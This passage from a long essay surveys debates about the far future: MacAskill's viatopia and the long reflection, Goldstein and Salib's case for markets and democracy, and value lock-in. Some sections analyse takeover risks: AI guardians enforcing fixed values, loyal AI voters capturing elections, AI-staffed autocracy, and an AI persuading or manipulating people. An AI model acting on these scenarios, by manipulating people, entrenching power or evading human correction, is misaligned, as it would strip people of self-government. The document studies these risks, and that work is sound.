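In a footnote, MacAskill defines viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one so good that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer today would see only about one chance in 10,000 of things going better.

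Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of extinction, worth 0, has an expected value of 54 and counts as a viatopia. A society certain to reach 45 doesn't, even if everyone in it is far happier than anyone alive today. MacAskill lists low catastrophic risk among the goods a viatopia could have, but this definition doesn't require it. For people who doubt that value can have numbers, he suggests an alternative that does require a very low chance of an astronomically bad outcome.

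MacAskill's definition leaves open what the best future is, so it doesn't bring back a blueprint of the kind Popper feared. But applying it requires comparing a society's prospects with the best feasible outcome. Sen thought people could compare two options without knowing the best one, just as they can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest. The definition also requires a single scale for ranking outcomes, and Berlin denied that one exists. MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, which makes the definition fairer to people who care how a future comes about, though no easier to apply. A benevolent dictatorship, for example, could fail the test even if everyone ended up happy.

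Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. One answer is that people can often see what is useful more easily than what is best, as in MacAskill's example of a teenager who gets a good education. But people know that education is useful because they have watched many earlier teenagers grow up, and they have no such experience with civilisations.

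A third commenter, Simon, asked where protopian and viatopian advice would differ, since protopians presumably want abundance and safety too. They would agree about most current problems but might disagree about a step that harms nobody alive. For example, governments might declare that the first company to reach a star system will own it. The investment would create jobs, and a protopian looking for urgent problems might find none. A viatopian would object that the rule could hand most of the future to whoever is ahead this century. The two might also disagree about accepting temporary losses, because MacAskill likens protopianism to always walking uphill, which is how the town that allowed flats got stuck. These differences are few, but they include disagreements about the irreversible steps that the long reflection would postpone. Goldstein and Salib, who would leave the far future to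 markets and democracy, object to viatopia as well.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's April 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* concludes that roughly 10,000 to a million people should share power if the aim is a near-best future. This assumes that they differ from one another as much as people picked at random.

The main model, which the essay credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which is assumed to be the correct aim. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. "Easygoers" care mostly about the Milky Way and let the others divide the distant galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. The essay then adds "destroyers", any one of whom could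 ruin everything.

The table shows the expected fraction of value, with and without destroyers, under the assumption that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival.

| People with power | No destroyers | 1 destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | almost 0% |

A small group probably won't include a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to include one, adding more people has little benefit and eventually brings in a destroyer. According to the essay, it is somewhat unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so the right-hand column may be too pessimistic.

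Sharing power with at least some people has other benefits. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obliging AI systems might never hear a good objection, and expanding from one powerholder to between ten and 100 provides most of the benefit of hearing objections. Larger groups can also fund things that everybody values slightly. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared project a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects, they gain from funding it together only if there are at least 1,000 of them.

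Ten thousand people is about one in 800,000 of the world's population. The essay doesn't recommend giving power to so few, and it acknowledges that fairness and legitimacy, which it leaves out, would favour a wider distribution. The numbers are very uncertain, since its estimate of the share of people who are bodhisattvas ranges from one in four to one in a million. The formula also gives the easygoers' happy lives almost no value compared with the distant galaxies, which most easygoers would dispute. The more convincing conclusion is that, even by this narrow standard, a takeover by a few like-minded people would be much worse than a rise in inequality that left many people with power.

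### Learning and becoming

Even if power is widely shared, the people who hold it may be tempted to let AI reflect for them. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges (2026) points out that estimates of the reflection's length have fallen from 10,000 years or more to perhaps months, because people expect AI to speed it up. He thinks this confuses two activities.

Torges distinguishes learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which means changing one's values and how one makes decisions. AI can speed up learning enormously, and he expects people to defer to systems that keep turning out to be right. He thinks AI can do much less to speed up becoming.

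Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that if he became a more whole person, he would no longer want revenge. Learning this doesn't stop him wanting revenge. Torges argues that values change through experience and practice, and that being told the result isn't a substitute. If the man let an AI decide for him, he would still have to choose whether it should act on his present values, the values he would come to have, or the moral facts, if there are any. It also wouldn't help for the AI to predict that he will forgive his enemy, because either he would have done so anyway or the prediction itself would have pushed him into it.

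Torges allows that learning would be enough if there are moral facts and everyone who grasps them feels an overwhelming desire to act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that people would be so easily motivated.

Torges thinks becoming takes as long as a human life, or perhaps several generations, but he gives little evidence. Some people convert to a religion within a week. Opinions also shifted in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, although the participants may have learned new facts without changing their values. Torges's objection to delegation doesn't depend on exactly how long becoming takes. It is close to Mill's view that people develop by making their own choices.

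Torges concludes that humanity can choose how long to reflect. It could finish within months if it handed its decisions to simulated successors who had reflected for thousands of years. But he expects those successors to seem extremely alien, and the people who had deferred to them would have to live in a world built for values they didn't share.

Some people would probably accept an AI's answer immediately, while others would want to raise children and grow old before deciding. A worldwide wait has to end for everyone at once, so it would hold back people who had finished reflecting or rush those who hadn't.

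## The 2026 case for relying on markets, democracy and free experiment

Nobody has to decide when a worldwide wait should end if it never begins. In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best way to manage even a future of superintelligent AI and settled galaxies. (Goldstein is a philosopher and Salib is a legal scholar.)

MacAskill had been much less confident in January, when he introduced viatopia in a Forethought essay. He warned that without a positive vision humanity would get whatever emerged from markets and geopolitics, and he saw little reason to expect anything close to the best outcome. Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates how liberal societies respond to danger. They compare longtermists to Karl Marx, who noticed real problems in early industry, such as downward pressure on wages, and predicted a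 crisis. Marx didn't foresee how voters, workers and inventors would react, and nobody in his time could have imagined that a coal miner's counterpart a century later might be an ultrasound technician.

### A question about institutions

Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes. They don't try to say what the best future is, since reasonable people disagree about that. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, find the conditions each one depends on, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would remove those conditions.

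They imagine a civilisation of humans and AIs spread over countless planets. Some planets govern themselves with little outside interference, while large regions agree on a few rules to keep the peace. Governments that cover wider areas demand less. This is close to the "liberal diversity of futures" that Ord mentioned to Fitch, except that humanity wouldn't pause to choose it.

In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's podcast, Goldstein and Salib called their view a "null hypothesis", meaning that people should keep it until they find good evidence against it. As of early December 2026, no defender of the long reflection seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper, so most of the replies below are ones that defenders could make but haven't.

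### Markets after superintelligence

Goldstein and Salib apply Hayek's argument against economic planning to powerful AI. Such an AI could process far more information than earlier planners, but much of what it needed would be tacit, or wouldn't exist until people faced a price. Faster computers wouldn't help it learn the toy maker's $22 limit for tin before she had any reason to work it out.

The argument would be less convincing if an AI could predict her limit from everything else it knew about her. Goldstein and Salib therefore add a second argument, based on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Competitive markets without market failures produce an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Governments can also reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth first. So even a perfect planner could not find a change that everybody would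 welcome.

That is a weak standard, though. If one man owns all the food and everyone else is starving, the outcome can still be efficient in this sense, because feeding the others would make him worse off. Most of what makes a market society decent comes from redistribution, which depends on politics.

The theorems also fail when one owner controls a market. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever reaches other star systems first could keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners often lose their advantage, as Standard Oil did. Hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib would rather divide space into clear, medium-sized holdings, even on a first-come basis, than have humanity own it in common.

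The oil comparison seems weak. An American court could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because the company was within its reach. If a company controlled a star system ten light years away, the court's order would take ten years to arrive, and anyone sent to enforce it would take longer. There is also no substitute for matter and energy in general. In the interview, Goldstein and Salib doubted that anyone could monopolise energy in space, because new suppliers could enter freely and add to the total. But the worry is that the first arrivals would keep them out.

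Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case against MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism about trade. Two groups that both want as much of the universe as possible may gain nothing by swapping galaxies, but they can still specialise. One could develop faster ships while the other developed better computers, and both would gain. But specialising doesn't give a small group a larger share of the value. If new technology doubled the value of every galaxy, a group with 1% of the galaxies would go from one point of value to two, while the other group would go from 99 to 198.

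### Which arguments for democracy survive

The table summarises the paper's findings on democracy.

| Argument | How it works | In the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | Many voters together are right more often than one voter | Weaker |
| Public goods | Leaders who need many supporters provide things everyone can use | About as strong |
| Commitment | Once poor people can vote, the rich can't easily take back concessions | Uncertain |
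| Error correction | Voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies | Stronger |
| Compromise | Groups with different values can bargain and share power | Possibly stronger |

The public goods argument rests mostly on arithmetic. A dictator with $1 billion to spend, who needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials, can give each of them $1 million. A president with the same budget who needs five million voters could give each only $200, so a health programme worth $300 to each person is a better way to win their votes. Goldstein and Salib see no reason this would change in a larger society.

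They concede that the argument from better judgement becomes weaker. If 101 people vote on a factual question and each has an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If better technology made each person right 99% of the time, the majority could improve on a single voter by at most one percentage point. And if all 101 relied on the same AI, their votes would contain little more information than one vote.

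Goldstein and Salib can concede this and still defend democracy, because Popper's case for democracy was error correction, which only requires voters to notice that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to matter more in future, since people will be less certain which policies work and a dictator might live for centuries.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this case, although it wasn't written as a reply. It argues that governments chase whatever issue is most prominent and neglect slower problems. They then hand more decisions to AI, and people gradually lose the ability to deliberate and object. Its remedies include protected budgets for prevention and deliberately slow decisions, which resemble a small part of the long reflection. The prediction is speculative, but voters can correct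 only the mistakes they notice in time. For example, a launch of fast, self-copying probes might look like a success until it was too late to stop them.

The paper's case for compromise is more persuasive. Future societies may include enhanced humans, software copies of people and many kinds of AI. They would have more to disagree about, and much more destructive weapons would make fighting more dangerous. Elections, legislatures and minority rights are among the few methods that have helped large groups live with their disagreements.

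### Viatopia and the 20% gamble

Goldstein and Salib call some longtermist proposals "faint-heartedly liberal" because the proposals sound liberal in general terms but could turn out illiberal in practice. They don't accuse MacAskill of wanting an illiberal outcome, and they praise several of his other suggestions, such as preventing AI-assisted coups and giving citizens access to AI advisers.

Their example against viatopia turns on its definition, which requires an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A small group of people with good morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success would achieve 50% of the value possible. Alternatively, society could keep markets and democracy and achieve 45% for certain. The expected values are

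0.2 × 50% = 10% for the coup

1 × 45% = 45% for liberal institutions

Liberal institutions do far better, but only the coup has any chance of producing a viatopia. Someone who wanted the best chance of reaching one would therefore support the coup. Goldstein and Salib aren't certain that viatopians would choose it, and they ask whether the answer would change if the liberal path were certain to achieve only 15%.

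A viatopian can reply that a definition isn't a rule for making decisions. She can use the 50% threshold to describe a good position for society and still choose the path with the higher expected value, which is the liberal path in both versions of the example. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote, rejects a similar threshold rule. It argues against simply maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, partly because other ways of improving the future may have comparable expected value. The example is a good warning against pursuing viatopia regardless of what is lost, but it probably isn't an objection to what MacAskill believes.

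The result also depends on the numbers. The calculation gives a failed coup no value at all. If a failed coup somehow left liberal institutions undamaged, the gamble would be worth

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 45% = 46%

which is slightly better than not trying. Coups that fail usually do a lot of damage, so this is unlikely, but the assumption about failure decides the case.

The certain 45% is also far above MacAskill's own estimate, in his work with Moorhouse, that the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value if humanity survives. If the liberal path were worth 8%, the coup would have the higher expected value. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberalism might achieve only 10%, and say it would still be the right choice if no other institutions did better. That is true, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a coup that did better. Somebody who thinks people have a right to govern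 themselves could reject the coup whatever its expected value. Goldstein and Salib can't give that answer within their argument, because they defend democracy by its results.

### Growth during the long reflection

On one interpretation of the long reflection, society would use the time to prepare for radical change. Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies produce radical change simply by growing. If output grew by 3% a year for 200 years, it would multiply by

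1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 370

(They give the figure as roughly 360.) People could spend 200 years preparing for a change of that size only if they first stopped it from happening, which would mean blocking even modest growth.

The argument works against a reflection that postpones all radical change, but much less well against Ord's version, which postpones only bold actions that could lock in much of the future. Humanity could become 370 times richer and still have nearly the whole galaxy left to make decisions about. Schmidt's long-term liberalism might even support a limited wait, because Schmidt thinks it can justify some restrictions on people alive now to protect the freedom of future people, as in climate policy.

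But growth would make a settlement ban harder to enforce. A ship that cost a year of today's world output would cost about one day's output after 200 years of such growth. A company or a religious movement might then be able to afford a project that only an alliance of governments could attempt now, so the authority would have many more people to watch.

Growth at this rate couldn't last through a 10,000-year reflection, at least if energy use had to grow with it. Energy use that rose by 3% a year would exceed the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,000 years. Settling other stars would delay this by only several centuries, even at nearly the speed of light, because the number of stars within reach would grow much more slowly than 3% a year. So the trade-off between growth and waiting is greatest in the early centuries.

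### A reflection that has already begun

Another possibility is that the long reflection is already happening. Goldstein and Salib point out that people in liberal societies have for centuries been arguing about what is valuable and revising their answers. If that counts as the long reflection, they don't see what new process its advocates are proposing.

A defender could answer that the long reflection adds a rule about irreversible steps. Liberal societies debate such steps, but nothing guarantees that the debate will finish before somebody acts. The paper itself recommends similar rules for elections. AIs could be far cheaper to create than people, and their makers could choose their political views. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that created 150 million loyal AI voters could win every election.

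To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what particular people want, capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They think many such rules would have to be in a constitution, where ordinary majorities could not change them. This is sensible, because a majority of AI voters could block any later correction. But it means they accept some restraints before anyone knows how things will turn out. A defender of the long reflection can say that a settlement ban has the same purpose, and the dispute is then over which steps are dangerous enough to restrict and for how long.

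### Reflection by machine

In a third interpretation, a superintelligent AI does the reflecting, and it might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if its conclusions were very different from what most people believe. Making people obey would be illiberal, while allowing the AI only to publish its arguments and try to persuade people would be liberal but might not change much.

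MacAskill chose persuasion in 2018, when he said that AI systems could offer arguments while people kept the final judgement. Persuasion might have more effect than Goldstein and Salib expect, since people could gradually come to accept even a strange conclusion. Abolitionists, too, began as a small minority with an argument. But an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would also be a problem, because people couldn't tell from their change of mind whether it had shown them a truth or manipulated them.

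Another episode of Forethought's podcast discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was better than they were at philosophy. It also raised the danger that training AIs to avoid moral conclusions that seem weird to humans might leave humanity with mediocre ones. An AI that had to win people's approval would be under similar pressure. In their interview, Goldstein and Salib said they would rather give votes to AIs that have their own values than defer to one AI on everything. Voting would give the AIs' views some weight without making them final, but it would require the rules about artificial voters.

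### Chickens and contented machines

The welfare theorems are about how well markets satisfy people's preferences, as shown by what people choose and can pay for. If farming a chicken does $5 worth of harm to the bird, a $5 tax would make the chicken's price reflect that harm, but if the bird's suffering doesn't matter, the right tax is zero. Sales and elections can't reveal which figure is correct, because chickens neither buy nor vote, so people have to work it out by moral argument. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an efficient market may fail to produce what is good according to theories of welfare based on pleasure or other objective goods.

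Advanced AI would make this worse, because people could design the preferences as well as satisfy them. If a company filled a galaxy with simple minds that wanted only to count to ten, over and over, nearly every preference there would be satisfied with very little effort. Most people would think something had gone badly wrong, but to explain why, they would need a theory of value based on more than satisfied preferences. Working out such a theory is one of the main purposes of the long reflection.

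### Whether power would stay divided

The case for democracy also assumes leaders will keep needing other people. Presidents need voters, and even dictators need soldiers who obey them. In the interview, Goldstein and Salib discussed how advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive by replacing those people with obedient machines. In the earlier $1 billion example, a dictator whose army and officials were all AIs could keep all the money.

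The paper suggests that the AIs might have goals of their own, so a ruler would have to bargain with them as earlier rulers bargained with the poor. But many AI companies are trying hard to make their systems obedient, and the need to bargain would restrain a dictator only if they failed. AIs that could extract concessions from a dictator also might not use them to help anyone else.

Goldstein and Salib have a better reply to the fear that governments would ignore people who no longer work. Oil states can often neglect their citizens because the state owns the oil and needs few workers to extract it. If citizens owned the AIs instead, the government would depend on them for taxes. If one company owned nearly all the AIs, voters could tax it heavily and share out the money, but only while elections still decide who controls the police and the army. So preventing a takeover looks more urgent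 than choosing between markets and a long reflection, and MacAskill agrees that it is a priority.

### What the history can prove

Goldstein and Salib rely heavily on the record of liberal institutions, which they credit with bringing societies through five upheavals, from the rise of factories to the spread of computers and the internet. Five successes are encouraging but don't rule out a considerable risk of disaster. If each upheaval had carried a 13% chance of disaster, independently of the others, humanity would have had about an even chance of getting through all five.

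The early record is also less democratic than it sounds. Even after the reform of 1832, fewer than one in ten British adults could vote. Workers won the vote and the welfare state later, partly because factories needed their labour and armies needed them to fight. On Forethought's podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed whether twentieth-century social democracy depended on twentieth-century technology. If it did, the success of social democracy is weaker evidence about a century in which machines could do the work and the fighting.

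The comparison with Marx has the same limitation. He was wrong about what would happen to capitalism, and many later predictions of collapse were wrong too. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions about the future, including the claim that only a radical new institution can save it, but they are less useful for judging a step that humanity could take only once.

### Free experiment against a formula

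The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Optimization and its Discontents* also favors what free people discover over what experts work out, but says little about elections. The institute funds and trains technologists who want AI to help people flourish. The essay attacks a theory of value that MacAskill had just proposed, and doesn't discuss the long reflection.

MacAskill presents the theory, which he is developing with Christian Tarsney, in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, draft of 24 April 2026). It starts from a problem about copies. Suppose three very different people have lives worth 90, 95 and 100. Raising all three lives to 100 would make the world better. On most theories only these numbers matter, so the improved world is as good as one containing three identical copies of the best-off person. The world of copies is therefore better than the original world. With digital minds, the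 best future might then be one excellent life, repeated as often as physics allowed.

MacAskill finds this hard to believe. He proposes that each additional life of the same kind adds less value, so that the total for that kind approaches a limit. In a simplified version, *n* billion equally happy lives of one kind might be worth 100*n*/(*n* + 10) points. Twenty billion lives of one kind would then be worth about 67 points, but ten billion of each of two very different kinds would be worth 100, with 50 from each kind. MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel, where a second lamp adds more if it shines on a dark part.

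The Cosmos Institute agrees that variety is better than copies but thinks MacAskill has misunderstood why. It draws on Humboldt and Mill to argue that variety is both a result of people's freedom to develop and a condition for it, so nobody should treat it as a quantity to maximise. The Institute also objects that MacAskill fits his map of possible experiences to his existing intuitions. He admits that he chose much of its structure because it gives the results he wants.

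That last complaint is fair, although most moral theories rely on intuitions at some point, including the intuition that freedom matters. The essay's use of Popper is less convincing. Popper argued that nobody can predict what people will discover, but MacAskill's theory ranks possible futures without predicting which will happen. A better objection is that his theory may leave out ways of living that nobody has imagined. A commenter asked whether refusing to theorise was an improvement, and a reply on the Cosmos Institute's site mentioned Thomas Malthus, whose predictions about population failed because he couldn't anticipate what people would discover. Malthus was too confident, but people corrected his theory partly by producing better ones.

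The Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it needs some way of telling which. The essay's objection would apply to a long reflection in which a few philosophers settled on a formula that everyone else had to live by, but not to a public conversation that treated such formulas as proposals while people went on living in different ways.

Freedom may not preserve variety, either. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill imagines many beings who each try to live as well as possible and all settle on the same kind of life. Each has chosen sensibly, but together they have lost the variety that they may all value. The Cosmos essay gives no clear reason to object, since nobody forced them. MacAskill suggests that they might prefer to coordinate, with different groups agreeing to live differently. On Goldstein and Salib's account, democracies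 are good at providing things that benefit everyone, so voters could support unusual communities as they now support museums and nature reserves. They would have to decide how much variety was worth paying for.

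## Whether lasting liberal pluralism is itself a lock-in (2022 to 2026)

Voters who subsidise an unusual community can change their minds at the next election. Goldstein and Salib want a more lasting arrangement, in which markets and democracy govern even the far future. But protecting open debate for ever would make part of the political order permanent, and people who reject open debate would have to live under it. If that counts as a lock-in, long-term liberalism has the fault that advocates of the long reflection want to avoid.

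MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people shouldn't lock in the Western values they have now, because those values are probably still far from the moral truth. He said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. By this reasoning, he would presumably have to leave elections and free speech open to revision too.

### The lock-in paradox

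MacAskill accepted a version of this charge in 2022. His "lock-in paradox" is that humanity has to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. The protections for his morally exploratory world would have to last as long as the exploration.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) gives a reason to think the paradox is unavoidable. If the chance that some group permanently fixes everyone's values is the same in every century, some group will almost certainly do it eventually, just as a constant risk of extinction makes extinction almost certain. A society can stay open indefinitely only if this risk keeps falling towards zero, which would mean that something about the society had already become very stable.

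Karl Popper described a similar problem in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", he wrote, because intolerant people would destroy a tolerant society that wasn't prepared to defend itself. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant opinions while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he thought a tolerant society should claim the right to use force against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

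Popper's society can decide case by case and admit later that it was too strict. West Germany's Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, but the authorities tolerated a new one from 1968. A permanent rule is harder to write, because whoever wrote it would have to predict which groups would be dangerous over the next million years, or leave the decision to an authority that lasted as long.

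### People who don't want to explore

In the book review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein points out that openness is itself a controversial value that future generations may regret. Stein still thinks keeping options open is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

Schliesser (2023) is more critical in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. MacAskill wrote that if some lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, though removing the risk altogether would be better. Schliesser replies that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded or don't want to take moral risks. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's idea that people's basic interest is in not having to take part in what they find repugnant, rather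 than in choosing their own ends.

A liberal order might leave the adults of a religious colony alone but require every child to learn about other ways of life. If the colony's members believe that hearing arguments against their faith endangers their souls, the parents would have to take part in something they consider a grave wrong. But for a daughter who doubts the faith, those lessons might be her only chance to discover that she could live differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, asks how anyone can preserve meaningful free choice without first deciding which things are meaningful. The colony's lawmakers would have to decide that, and either answer would wrong somebody.

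Every legal system overrules some people's deepest convictions, so this isn't yet a lock-in. It becomes one if neither the people it overrules nor any of their descendants can ever change it.

### How an institution could keep its values

No constitution has lasted long enough to be this kind of lock-in. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes changed because a ruler died and the successor had different ideas, or because soldiers refused to obey. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

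The first is to preserve the founders' intentions. Today people have to guess what a dead lawmaker would have thought about a new invention. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood the founders' aims and consult it. It could also keep several copies and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, most of the copies would be corrupted about once in 3,400 times with three copies, and about once in two billion with 11.

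Next, the institution has to act on those intentions, which it could do by replacing human officials and soldiers with AI systems that shared its goals. An AI's values might still drift as it learned new things. For important decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy that had not had a chance to drift, or have several copies with different experiences vote. In the extreme case, it could ban the kinds of philosophy that might change its systems' values.

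Finally, lasting liberal pluralism has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues consider a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or leaving to settle empty parts of space.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that people will learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which no one can yet do reliably. They think it more likely than not that a society could then stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They claim only that this is feasible, and leave largely open whether anyone would want to do it.

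This mechanism does not depend on which values it preserves. Finnveden and colleagues list both reverence for a particular religion and democratic decision-making as possible goals. The same AI guardians that could keep a tyrant's family in power could instead block only laws that abolished elections. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that resisted all change except through a few approved means, such as voting or moral reflection.

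However, AI guardians would close off one way people have improved old constitutions. Judges can reinterpret even unamendable clauses. The Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed equal protection of the laws in 1868, when many of its supporters accepted separate schools for black and white children. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that such schools violated the amendment. A guardian that consulted the stored minds of 1868 might well have kept upholding segregation. Its designers could instead tell it to follow the best current understanding of equality, but then somebody would have to decide whose understanding was best.

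### Whether liberal checks prevent lock-in

Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has been dominant in this sense. Elections, divided power and individual rights exist largely to prevent such dominance. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that groups with different values would agree to create a dominant institution. Such groups can already bind themselves with contracts and laws of various strengths, and it isn't clear why they would prefer a bargain that AI enforced for millions of years. In an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser argued that anyone who fears rigid values should think about which institutions prevent empires.

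This is a reasonable answer to the fear that liberal societies will drift into permanent tyranny, but it doesn't answer the charge that liberalism is itself a lock-in. If, for a million years, liberal checks prevented any institution from becoming dominant, the checks themselves would have lasted that long, and people who wanted a different system would have failed to get one throughout.

Lock-in may not need a dominant institution either. Finnveden and colleagues included one to show that stability was possible in at least that case, but they suspect that values might settle without it if nobody aged and there were no more major technologies to invent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes another route, in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. If an attacker needs 100 times a defender's resources, somebody who owns 1% of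 all star systems can hold them against everyone else combined, who have only 99 times as much. Owners might trade or give away their systems, but no election elsewhere could take them, so the first division of space could last indefinitely.

Hanson points out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that competition could also make values stop changing. In a stable universe, rival groups might keep competing until the values that best helped them compete became the most common. Liberal checks on government wouldn't prevent this, and free competition might hasten it.

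The checks may also be too slow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) considers a century's worth of technological change in a decade, and warns that people would have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that speed, a president would govern through 40 years' worth of change in a four-year term. Liberal societies might use AI to speed up their courts and legislatures, but voters would still need time to notice that something had gone wrong.

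### Whether fixed values would matter

Goldstein and Salib's second answer is that a lock-in of values might do little to weaken the case for liberal institutions. Markets improve people's lives even when the people in them are selfish. A baker whose moral views never change still has a reason to sell good bread. So even if everyone's values stopped changing, markets and well-run democracies might produce more welfare than any alternative.

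Goldstein and Salib contrast this with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's view, which assumes that a good future requires people who are trying to make it good to have at least some power. They admit that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences. That is a large concession, because fixed values would make a mistake about whether chickens matter, for example, permanent.

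Goldstein and Salib also hope that liberal societies will keep improving morally. MacAskill worries that people may avoid moral truths they would rather not know, and Goldstein and Salib answer that people who shut out other views also make it harder to spread their own. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without followers, while an evangelist who keeps talking to people risks changing his own mind. If open exchange favours the truth, true beliefs should gradually spread. But the religious colony would face the same pressure whether its beliefs were true or false, and its members would become rarer even if nobody banned it.

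Their boldest suggestion, one of their possible rules for AI voters, is that the law might require new AIs to vary at random in their politics, or might require "the installation of basic liberal values". A human child can learn liberal values at school and reject them at 20. If an AI's makers built those values in so firmly that it could never reject them, and AIs later became most of the population, support for liberalism would no longer be evidence that liberalism was working well. That would plainly lock in values, though for a good reason.

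### Boundaries instead of control

Carlsmith wrote about this kind of power over later generations in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. In one essay, he discusses C. S. Lewis's fear that one generation will eventually learn to shape the minds of all later ones, and considers how to avoid tyranny towards the future. Parents and teachers already influence what later people value, so avoiding tyranny can't require avoiding all influence. Giving people reasons they can examine seems better than rewriting their motives, although this distinction is harder to apply to a mind that somebody has to design from scratch.

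In another essay, Carlsmith discusses a standard thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Besides having no interest in paperclips, people would also object that the AI kills them and takes their things. An eccentric who loved paperclips but kept them on her own land would be a harmless neighbour. Carlsmith therefore thinks norms of cooperation and respect for boundaries matter a great deal between beings who want different things. People who forget this may come to see anyone with slightly different values as a threat to the whole future, and conclude that they must take control of it first.

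This is probably the most attractive defence of lasting pluralism, because it requires people to respect their neighbours without having to approve of them. But somebody has to decide where the boundaries lie and enforce them. If the eccentric creates a million conscious minds on her own land and torments them, most people would want to intervene. An order that forbade intervention would be imposing a view about which beings count. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly what respect for boundaries requires.

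### Many ways of life under one authority

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes two things that people often call pluralism. A system has outcome pluralism if it produces a variety of results. It has procedural pluralism if the people it affects also have authority over the categories it uses, what counts as evidence, and how to revise it.

One of Mushkani's cases is a project to train an image-generating AI to design more inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to turn them into training data. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer could mean that the two images were equally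 good, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that participants disagreed in a way that shouldn't have been forced into a choice between two images.

The paper is about software, but the distinction also applies to a constitution for the galaxy. If the founders defined a harm as something that one human does to another, a million societies could still differ in their religions, families and economies. The galaxy would have outcome pluralism, but nobody alive could question the authority they lived under. A society that came to believe animals could also be wronged would be free to stop farming them, but it could never get the definition changed.

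### Peace without shared values

The British philosopher John Gray thought that liberals were wrong to want everyone to live under liberal principles. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he distinguished toleration that aims at rational agreement on the best way to live from toleration that aims at peace between people who will never agree. Gray, who learned a great deal from Berlin, favoured the second, which he called *modus vivendi*. He thought that liberal democracy was only one of several kinds of government that could be legitimate.

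On this view, the religious colony wouldn't have to teach its children about other religions or hold elections, as long as it left its neighbours alone. Gray still expected governments to meet some minimum standards, which ruled out horrors such as genocide. Kukathas reaches a similar position in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he pictures society as a group of islands, some of them quite illiberal, in a sea of mutual toleration.

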